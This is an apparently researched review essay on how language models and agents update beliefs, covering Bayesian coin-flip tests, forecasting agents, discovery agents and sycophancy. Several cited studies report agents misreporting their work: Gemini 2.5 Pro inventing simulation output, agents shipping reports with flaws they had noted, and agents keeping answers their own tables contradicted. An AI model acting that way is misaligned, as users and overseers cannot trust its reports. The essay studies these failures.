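The corrected scores for the language models were negative in every round, whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, replaced them with generic labels, or disguised the task as a choice among things like cars and trees. High figures tended to fall and low ones to rise, so the models were not entrenched. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to the data.

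The argument about starting figures that are too low also applies here to ones that are too high. If a model starts out too sure that a particular ligand is best, good evidence will lower its confidence, and the slope will be negative even if the model weighs every result correctly. The first results changed confidence about three times as much as later ones, which fits both overconfident starting figures and overreaction. A second measure also found too much movement, but either explanation could account for that too. Both explanations rule out entrenchment in these experiments.

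We can't conclude that newer models have overcome entrenchment, because Akke and colleagues changed the task, the supply of evidence, the judge's procedure and the statistic as well as the models. They suggest that their result complements the earlier one, and that entrenchment appears when models have no data to respond to.

### Can models do the arithmetic?

An agent might also depart from Bayes' theorem because it can't carry out the calculation. Researchers first tested this with coin flips, where the right answer is easy to compute. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the martingale test to sequences whose order carries no information, and the models failed. But Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a wrong idea of the coin's bias and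 then update roughly as they should, so most of the error comes from the starting opinion.

One way to reconcile these results is to average over different orderings of the data. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) accepts that models break the martingale property but argues that they come close to ideal performance on this average. An agent sees its observations in only one order, so a good average gives little assurance that it will perform well on that order.

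In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models of different sizes one coin flip per turn for 100 turns. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about the coin and then sees six heads in eight flips should put the chance of another head at (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.70. The models usually moved their estimates in the right direction, but the smaller ones tended to stay too close to 0.50, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

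The layout of the text can matter as much as the evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, a coin-toss study from November 2026, 16 new tosses followed a record of 64. The new tosses make up a fifth of the data, so a Bayesian would give them a weight of 0.20. Qwen3.8-27B gave them a weight of 0.76 when they were in a separate segment. By another measure, the model treated the old record as if it contained only 21 tosses with the separate segment, and 111 when the new tosses continued on the same line. The way a scaffold formats a result can therefore lead the same model to give new evidence too little weight or too much.

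The most useful recent test is in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which gave models two tasks. In one, they ran experiments to work out which of eight classes an invented protein belonged to, and the prompt supplied the prior probabilities and the exact chance of every result. In the other, they played Twenty Questions about animals. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the true answer was at least 0.30 lower than an ideal Bayesian's.

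With reasoning on, the newer open models came very close to the exact probabilities in the protein task, and Gemma-4-31B performed as well as the ideal Bayesian. In Twenty Questions it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues then made the protein task too complex to solve by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but had no way to run one, so it made up the output. Given Python, it wrote a working simulation and again came close to the right answer.

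Current reasoning models can apply Bayes' theorem when someone gives them the likelihoods. Agents are rarely given likelihoods, and Murphy's forecasting agent was bad at estimating them from web pages. The harder problem for an agent is probably deciding how much an observation should count.

An agent's probabilities can also become inconsistent over time. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related events, such as a film getting a rating of at least 90% and at least 95%. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of contradiction. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. An agent that restarts or compacts its context can lose this consistency unless it stores its probabilities.

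Long interactions may also weaken updating. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes games in which a model had to infer hidden facts, such as its opponent's strategy, over several rounds. As the games went on, the models' updates became smaller and matched Bayesian updates less well. Updates normally shrink as there is less left to learn, but the worsening match suggests that the models were underreacting to late evidence.

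### Forecasts revised as news arrives

News is closer to the evidence agents usually deal with, because it comes without stated likelihoods. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and dated news items. They asked models for a forecast before and after seeing each item, then compared the change with the change in the human forecasters' combined prediction.

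Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often move in the right direction but not far enough. Their results only weakly support the claim about direction. The best model matched the human forecasters on whether to raise, lower or keep a forecast in only 35% of cases. When the models were asked directly which way the news pointed, the highest match rate rose to 49%. Giving the larger models all the earlier news as well made them worse.

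Part of the apparent sluggishness may come from the answer format. Models gave their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10, with a description for each whole number. If they kept to whole numbers, they couldn't express a shift from 60% to 65%, a kind of change human forecasters often make. The human forecasters may also have changed their forecasts for reasons other than the retrieved article. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about current agents.

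*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (November 2026) tracked two versions of DeepForecaster, a forecasting agent that records its probability as it researches a question. On 408 questions from three benchmarks, forecasts generally improved between the first and last recorded probabilities.

Some individual reversals were large. One question asked whether a price would reach $188 during a particular week. The agent found a reported daily high of $189.33 and put the probability at 0.98. It then discovered that the rules counted only prices after the market was created, and lowered its estimate to 0.58, then 0.47, then 0.45, which reduced the odds by a factor of about 60. Another question asked whether a television episode would include the word "leprechaun". The agent started at 0.04 because the word is uncommon. It later raised its estimate to 0.95, and the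 answer was yes.

An entrenched agent would be unlikely to have made either change, but two examples can't establish how often such reversals happen. An improving Brier score shows that research helped, but not that the agent revised its confidence enough. An agent that changed its confidence by half as much as it should after every result would usually improve too.

### When the starting figure is out of date

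In a long investigation, the starting opinion about each new hypothesis should reflect what the agent has already found. This matters a great deal for the research agent in *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), which uses changes in belief to decide what to investigate. The agent proposes a hypothesis about a dataset, asks a language model how likely it is, tests it by running code, and asks again. A large change in the model's estimate, called Bayesian surprise, counts as a discovery and steers the search towards similar hypotheses. On 21 datasets, the agent made 5% to 29% more discoveries than competing methods, and human experts also found about two-thirds of its discoveries surprising.

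AutoDiscovery has a flaw: it prompts the model for each starting figure without mentioning earlier findings. Suppose the model gives a hypothesis 0.40 before the test and 0.80 after it. If related earlier findings should already have raised the starting figure to 0.65, most of the apparent surprise comes from leaving them out. The change was also predictable from information the agent already had, which violates the martingale property.

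In a June 2026 successor, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues measured how often this happens. Before asking the model for its starting confidence, they showed it the 25 most similar hypotheses that the agent had already tested, with their results. A finding counted as surprising if confidence then changed by at least 0.3. The average number of surprises per run of 200 hypotheses fell by 31.8 from 85.1, or about 37.5%, and they describe the surprises that disappeared as spurious.

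That percentage is a net figure. The earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, by moving the starting figure away from where it would end up after the test. So the earlier findings did change the model's opinion, usually for the better but sometimes for the worse. Showing it every earlier finding removed slightly fewer surprises than showing it the 25 most similar.

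Human experts gave a lower estimate, judging earlier findings informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (29.5%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). The experts saw only the five most similar findings, which may explain some of the difference.

Rewarding the agent based on the updated starting figures didn't by itself lead it to more real surprises. Agarwal and colleagues got about 31% more by also making it skip duplicates, favour unfamiliar topics, and skip any hypothesis whose starting figure had moved by more than 0.2 because of earlier findings. Skipping those hypotheses saves effort when the earlier findings are right, but when they are misleading, the agent misses the test that could have corrected them. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when stronger or conflicting evidence appears.

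## Do agents disregard contrary evidence that they have recorded themselves?

Most agents never write down a confidence figure, so researchers can't calculate how well they update it. But researchers can compare the results in an agent's log with its conclusion, and they often find that the conclusion doesn't take the results into account. Some agents obtain a result and never use it. Others notice that the evidence for an answer is missing or supports a different one, but give the answer anyway or explain the conflict away. Any of these can be reasonable, since results can be irrelevant or wrong, so interpreting each study requires knowing exactly what it counted.

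### Results that agents never use

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran research agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four of the domains, such as setting up a molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure. In three others, it had to work out which ions a solution contains, the structure of a molecule from its spectra, or how the resistors in a circuit are connected. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, was in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

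To study how the agents reasoned, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of 626 logs into graphs:

1. Claude labelled passages in the log as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, commitments or final answers. Every tool result counted as evidence.
2. It drew arrows between the passages, for example from a test to its result, from evidence to a judgement that used it, or from evidence to a hypothesis that it contradicted. Each label and arrow needed a supporting quotation from the log.
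3. Ríos-García and colleagues then searched the graphs for set patterns. If a piece of evidence had no arrow to any later judgement, hypothesis or commitment, the log contained "evidence non-uptake".

In 68% of the logs, the agent failed to take evidence into account, and in 53% it left at least one hypothesis untested. The agent never revised a hypothesis in 71% of the logs, and it revised one in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

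The 68% is the share of logs that contain at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If an agent left one result in 20 unused, and each log contained 22 results, 68% of its logs would contain at least one. Agents that run more tests have more chances to leave a result unused. This may be why Claude, which tended to make the most tool calls, had the highest rate.

| Share of logs that contain the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
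|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Hypothesis revised because of evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |

These figures come from a table in an appendix. A paragraph in the same appendix gives quite different ones, such as evidence-driven revision in 4% of Claude's logs and 1% of GPT-4o's, but only the table's figures are consistent with the overall rates.

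The second row, unresolved contradictions, is the most relevant to whether agents disregard contrary evidence. In these logs, the agent had evidence against a hypothesis and neither changed the hypothesis nor considered an alternative. This happened in about 18% of logs, averaged over the three models, which is far less than 68%. The other measures are less direct, because an unused result may be irrelevant and an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise.

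The way Claude drew the graphs also made it easy for evidence to look unused. It was told to leave out an arrow when uncertain, and the search for unused evidence looks for missing arrows. The rules also didn't allow an arrow straight from a result to the next test, so if an agent listed the files in a folder and then opened the right one without comment, the list would count as unused. This may partly explain why the rate was highest in routine workflows, at 82%, compared with 60% in the tasks that required discovering something. Unused results matter least in workflows, where many only confirm that a step worked. Untested hypotheses matter more, and they were more common in the discovery tasks (63%) than overall.

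Claude annotated the logs and was also one of the subjects, but there is little sign that it favoured itself. Three human experts reviewed 25 of the logs and agreed with 95.7% of its annotations, slightly more than they agreed with one another (92.6%). However, they seem to have judged mainly the labels and arrows that Claude had made, so the check is weaker evidence of whether it left any out.

It can be hard to judge whether an agent disregarded evidence. In one published example, Claude was trying to identify a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one. It then simulated the spectrum of one structure after another without finding the answer. The annotation treats the list as unused, but Claude wrote that it was looking back at the list and focusing on candidates with a particular chemical group, so it may have used the list badly rather than ignored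 it.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the models and that better scaffolds won't fix it. They estimated each model's reasoning ability from separate questions and found that it accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success, while the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%. But task success doesn't directly measure how agents treat evidence. They also compared only two simple scaffolds and made graphs from the logs of just one. Neither scaffold keeps a hypothesis record, so one like the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol could still make a difference.

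In another experiment, agents started partway through a task, after steps from an earlier attempt had been replayed. When the task was to build a machine-learning model, one or two steps from a successful attempt were enough to raise the success rate above normal. To identify ions or molecules, agents needed almost the whole successful attempt. On those two tasks, which agents normally solved 20% to 80% of the time, replaying most of a failed attempt cut the success rate to 12% or less. Agents that took over a mistaken investigation therefore rarely recovered. In the ion task, the replayed tests also used up part of a limited sample, so agents may not have had enough left to find the mistake.

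These rates may not hold for current agents, because the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

An agent can also fail to use lessons it stored during earlier tasks. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested whether agents relied on two kinds of stored experience, full logs and condensed summaries, by altering each. Agents reliably used the logs but often overlooked or misread the summaries. Some of this neglect was harmless because the model already knew enough to do the task. Still, recording an agent's theory in a short note doesn't ensure that the agent will use it.

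### Noticing without acting

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, and changed the evidence themselves. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about biological datasets that record how active each gene is in each cell. For every question they made three altered versions of the data:

- In the control version, they shuffled and renamed things without affecting the evidence.
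- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- In the reversed version, they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

The researchers confirmed each change with a statistic chosen in advance, then ran the same agents on every version. Each run started from scratch, so the agents had no earlier conclusions to defend. They did have opinions from training, and the three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) answered 83% of the questions correctly without any data, compared with 95% with the original data. The agents' answers changed no more often with the control version than when a run was repeated.

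With the evidence withdrawn, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the credit for the original answers. In 35% of these runs the agent stated that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those (about 29% of all runs with withdrawn evidence) it gave the original answer anyway. Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting".

In one case, Opus 5.5 had to name the gene that the researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a tendon. The right answer was PECAM1, but Zhang and Li had deleted that gene from the data. Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

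PECAM1 was a sensible guess on a multiple-choice test, because the other three genes are well-known markers of other kinds of cell. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. Their credit for the original answers fell from 77% to 31%. So more than half of the apparent failure came from the answer format, which gave the agents no way to act on what they had noticed.

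Reversed evidence is a better test because the data support a definite answer. The Claude agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. The extra option made less difference here, reducing credit for the original answers from 30% to 21%.

Keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake. Zhang and Li altered one dataset so that RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells, appeared to be active in the cone cells instead. Sonnet 5 concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "from known biology". It was right that something was wrong with the column, and many biologists would have reasoned the same way.

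But this defence doesn't cover most cases, because most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict with the data. Agents also failed to follow a third of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types. And Zhang and Li point out that agents like Sonnet doubted the measurements selectively, when the results contradicted the expected answer, which is a bias even if some of the doubts turn out to be justified.

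The agents often registered that something was wrong without changing their answers, so their own ratings were more informative than the answers. At the end of each run, the agent gave a confidence figure and rated how well the data supported its answer. Claude claimed full support in 84% of the runs where it followed the reversed data, but in only 13% of those where it kept the original answer. Average confidence fell from 90 out of 100 with the original data to 77 with reversed evidence and 69 with withdrawn evidence.

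A lack of skill doesn't explain the result. For ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, so that the models could no longer rely on what they knew about the genes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With the codes, the Claude agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, compared with 58% on the same questions with real names.

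More capable models weren't clearly better at following reversed evidence. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, followed it in 72% of runs, Opus 5.5 in 59% and Sonnet 5 in 52%, while the two versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 63% and 65%. With only 18 questions, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 39% to 80%.

Ordinary scoring hides all of this because the benchmark marks every answer against the original key. After a reversal, an agent that followed the data scored below one that ignored them nearly nine times in ten. An AI judge that read a condensed version of each agent's analysis alongside the same key did no better.

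### Stated, then explained away

Agents that write full reports often discuss contrary evidence without changing their conclusions. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 research tasks based on published papers, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In each run, the agent had to plan the work, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it. A judge agent read each report together with the code, data and logs, and matched any failures it found to a list of 45 kinds.

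In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work but delivered the work without fixing it. This was the most common failure. In 60.8% of runs, the agent acknowledged contrary evidence during the analysis but ignored it in the conclusion.

One agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network and reported in the first line of its abstract that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that over 60% is typical. In its review section, the agent wrote that the comparison was "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a basic forecast instead, either of which would have taken very little work. It did neither and left the abstract unchanged.

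Another agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested how accurately models could detect slips in data the agent had generated. It declared its hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85%, although accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier version of the experiment with larger slips. The agent considered whether its data might be harder than real data and called this "plausible", but dismissed the idea with arguments that, according to Fei and colleagues, didn't address it. Making the test harder may have been sensible, because a test that models pass perfectly isn't very informative. But the two results together show only that accuracy depends on how difficult the data are, which doesn't refute the hypothesis.

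A third agent, using GLM-5.2, wrote in its review that it might have built a dataset in which no model could gain much from combining two kinds of input. It still concluded that combining them doesn't help.

The 82.5% figure probably overstates how often agents disregard evidence. Every agent had to criticise its own report as the last stage of the task, so most reports would contain some criticism. An agent that finds a flaw, can't fix it and reports it prominently has done what a careful researcher would do. The runs also had fixed limits on time and text, and Fei and colleagues don't report how much the agents had left when they found the flaws.

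The judge is another source of error. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, the experts had found 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found 81% of the failures the experts reported. There are no separate figures for each kind of failure, and Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group that includes unfixed flaws. The 60.8% figure belongs to a different group and is more relevant here, but it also depends on what the judge counted as contrary evidence and whether it decided that the conclusion took that evidence into account.

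Eulig (2026), in *Position*, examined a smaller set of runs in more detail: 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. The agents had access to a physics simulation in which a detector buried in ice records the arrival times of photons. They had to find a property of those times that distinguishes muons from electrons.

In seven of the 28 runs, Eulig's recalculation confirmed the agent's result, but the data contradicted the agent's explanation. Eulig calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism". The conference abstract of *Position* counts eight such runs. The full paper counts one fewer, apparently because the result of one run failed the recalculation.

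Agents disregarded recorded evidence in only four of the seven cases, where the contradiction was in their own tables. In the other three, the agents never calculated the quantity that would have exposed their mistake.

One of these four agents, which used Opus 4.6, claimed that the geometry of a muon's path spreads its photons over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread at the closest distance was 6.73 nanoseconds, almost the same as the 6.52 for electrons. The agent also rejected a better measure, the share of photons that arrive in the first nanosecond, saying that neither particle consistently had the higher share. In its table, the share was higher for muons at all three distances.

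Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the clearest example of explaining a result away. At 10 and 20 metres, its data showed a wider spread for muons than for electrons, as it expected. At 25 metres the order reversed, with 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. The agent reported the reversal, attributed it to "increased photon scattering" without testing this, and still called the spread "a robust indicator". When Eulig combined many runs, muons had the wider spread at 25 metres too, so the reversal was a chance fluctuation. The agent was right not to abandon its measure because of one reading, but it should have suspected chance, since there were only about four photons per event at that distance.

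Ríos-García and colleagues report a case with a weaker excuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule from a spectrum that shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position. Its candidate was an isopropyl ester, but one signal had six hydrogens in the simulated spectrum for that candidate and three in the measured spectrum. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations "can have errors". A simulation can easily put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but that kind of error doesn't explain the mismatch, because the number of hydrogens follows from the structure of the molecule.

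We can't say how often agents explain contrary evidence away. Fei and colleagues' 60.8% also includes agents that mentioned such evidence and moved on without addressing it. Eulig alone annotated the 28 runs and presents them as proof that the problem exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

### When agents do revise

Agents in these studies also changed their minds. In five of the Opus 4.6 runs, Eulig gave the agents instructions containing the false claim that electrons should have the larger share of early photons. All five agents calculated the share and reported that the opposite was true. One of them was the agent that later defended its own explanation without checking it properly, even though its own table contradicted it. Comparing the two cases isn't quite fair, because the instructions told the agents to calculate the quantity that refuted the false claim but didn't tell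 them to test their own explanations.

To know how often agents revise when they should, we need to know how often they face good evidence against what they think. Logs of ordinary runs are a poor way to measure this. Ríos-García and colleagues found evidence-driven revision in 26% of all logs, but that total includes logs in which the evidence never contradicted anything. Fei and colleagues counted only failures, so in a run without an unfixed flaw, the agent could have fixed its mistakes or never noticed any.

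Zhang and Li avoid this problem because they created and verified the contrary evidence. Their study therefore gives the best available estimate for recent models, but it covers only opinions that come from training, not hypotheses that agents formed earlier in the same investigation. The rate depends heavily on how much the model already knows. On the ten questions about named genes, the Claude agents' answers after a reversal still earned 36% of the credit for the original answer, compared with 4% when the names were hidden.

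## Why would a model trust its own earlier conclusion over a new observation?

Agents often don't use results that contradict their conclusions, and some report such a result but still give the answer it contradicts. Researchers have proposed several causes inside the model. Most of the experiments use short, simple questions, so they are better evidence of what can happen inside a model than of why a particular agent behaves as it does. Any explanation also has to account for why the same models often give up correct answers when someone objects.

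### Seeing its own answer

A model may stick to an answer because the conversation shows that it gave that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested this by asking Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then showed it an answer from an invented second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

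Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, those rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information.

Three more experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Gemma wasn't just copying. On an easy question about which of two numbers is even, the researchers replaced its visible answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time. It changed its real answers 8.8% of the time.
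- The effect was about as large with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt. It therefore doesn't depend on text in the prompt outweighing knowledge from training.
- The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials with it visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

The last result suggests that the label "your answer" matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also suggests this. Models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output that they corrected when the same mistakes came from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, so the models were mostly able to find the mistakes.

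GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see, but all of these models are now old. The contrary information was another model's opinion, not a measurement. An agent also has a better reason than Gemma to rely on an earlier conclusion, because it may summarise hours of work that the agent can't repeat.

### Seeing its own mistakes

Earlier errors can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong, then checked whether it updated the total correctly on turn 100. A wrong total carried over from turn 99 didn't count as an error.

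The model made more new errors when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models performed better with a long history but still showed the effect. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to continue a pattern, or that a model works more independently when its earlier reasoning is not in its context. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, but an agent in the middle of an investigation usually has to, because it builds on what it has already found.

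This experiment shows a model becoming less accurate, not defending a conclusion. Sinha and colleagues looked for something similar in realistic tasks by reading annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning. In some, the agent noticed that something had failed but blamed the wrong cause because of what it had written earlier. An agent with "API X is down" in its notes could likewise blame an outage after getting an error message about an expired password. But the study didn't compare these runs with ones whose histories had been corrected, so the estimates can't establish that the earlier text caused the failures.

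### A conclusion without its evidence

A model may also fail to account for how much evidence a conclusion rests on. *Same Answer, Different Future* tested this in nine open models by giving them 64 coin tosses, either as a list or as a count of heads and tails. A Bayesian would treat the two as the same evidence. The researchers then added new tosses and used the models' responses to calculate how much weight the old evidence carried, measured in tosses.

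The models should have given the old evidence the weight of 64 tosses. They gave it the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when it was presented as a list and 9 to 151 when it was presented as counts, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Sixteen new tosses should get 20% of the total weight, but they get less than 10% if the old evidence is treated as 151 tosses and 64% if it is treated as 9. The same summary can therefore lead one model to give new evidence too little weight and another to give it too much.

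According to the paper, these models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out its weight again from whatever text they reread. When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, the old evidence carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models also followed the written count when it was wrong. A bare note that "API X is down" gives an agent even less information for judging how much weight the conclusion deserves, though nobody has run this test on agents' notes.

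Research on models' internal activity suggests that an old judgement may also persist because the model reuses the confidence it formed at the time. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) concludes that a model forms a confidence signal while it answers, before it knows that anyone will ask for a rating, and retrieves that signal later. These signals affect behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers raised the confidence-related activity inside Gemma 3 27B from the lowest setting to the highest, and the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar effect in the newer Gemma 4 31B.

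If an agent's stated confidence partly reflects how committed it was when it answered, that confidence could be slow to change when new evidence arrives. But these interventions tested whether a model answers or abstains, so they don't show that the earlier signal persists after a contrary observation.

People also keep conclusions after the evidence for them is discredited. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. After learning that the scores were invented, people given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores did. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. One common explanation is that people think of reasons for their apparent success or failure and still believe those reasons after learning that the scores were invented.

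An agent's written explanations could have a similar effect, but the resemblance doesn't show that the cause is the same. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and received no advice, its final confidence almost exactly matched a Bayesian's. So its bias depended on seeing that answer, a line of text that a scaffold could remove and that has no obvious counterpart in people.

### Text that changes the belief itself

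Models don't simply cling to their first opinion, and a long context can change their stated positions substantially. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long political texts, but only 10.8% after researching the same topics itself, which mostly added short excerpts and summaries to its context.

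Geng and colleagues also tested which part of the reading changed the models' positions. For a small set of texts and questions, they removed the sentences closest in meaning to the question, and separately showed the models only those sentences. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific facts about the topic. Their results for Grok 4 support this only partly, because either part alone had nearly the full effect. With conservative texts, the model changed 90% of its positions after reading them in full, 83% to 90% without the relevant sentences, and 77% to 90% with only those sentences. The method may also have missed relevant sentences worded differently from the question.

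The models moved towards what they had read, often away from where they started, so this drift isn't entrenchment. It could still strengthen an agent's theory if most of the text in its context is the agent's own work, written on the assumption that the theory is true. Geng and colleagues didn't test that case, and they don't establish what causes the drift.

### Rewards for a definite answer

Training may also discourage models from admitting doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, more than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

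"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know.

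This can explain why a model gives an answer it has reason to doubt, but not why it prefers its old answer to a new one. A model that maximizes its score under ordinary marking should switch as soon as another answer becomes more likely. Zhang and Li's results are consistent with this distinction: the option to call the data insufficient helped much less when the evidence supported another answer than when evidence was missing.

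Kalai and colleagues also argue from incentives, but they didn't train a model under each scoring rule and compare how the models revised their answers. They include OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Those results show that calibration worsened during training, but not that rewards for guessing caused it.

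### Why do the same models give in to people?

All of these explanations must account for how easily models back down. *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona, 2026) describes tests of seven older models in long conversations that repeated false statements or argued for them. The models were more easily misled about obscure topics, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same claim. DeepSeek-R1 seemed the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

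*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London that found the same weakness in 15 models. When the researchers objected to correct climate answers, all 15 models gave up a significant share of them, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give separate results for each model. In Illingworth's own 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, no model gave way at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept saying that the claim was false, but the free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations. In four of those five, Illingworth had claimed to be a climate scientist. This small test suggests that the problem varies a lot between current products.

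Kumaran and colleagues found stubbornness and yielding in the same model. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after contrary advice by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' theorem requires, while it adjusted to agreeing advice almost correctly. In a two-way choice, contrary advice should change someone's mind only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own confidence. Gemma gave in far more easily:

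| Stated accuracy of the advice | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of | A Bayesian would switch below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The first row is the most striking, because advice that is right half the time is worth nothing.

When Gemma could see its own answer, the two errors partly cancelled. After contrary advice, its confidence was 0.09 too high when the answer was visible and 0.30 too low when it was hidden. An agent can therefore seem to weigh evidence sensibly because it makes two opposite errors. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, but say this can't fully explain the results, because a model that was merely deferential should also give too much weight to advice that agrees with it.

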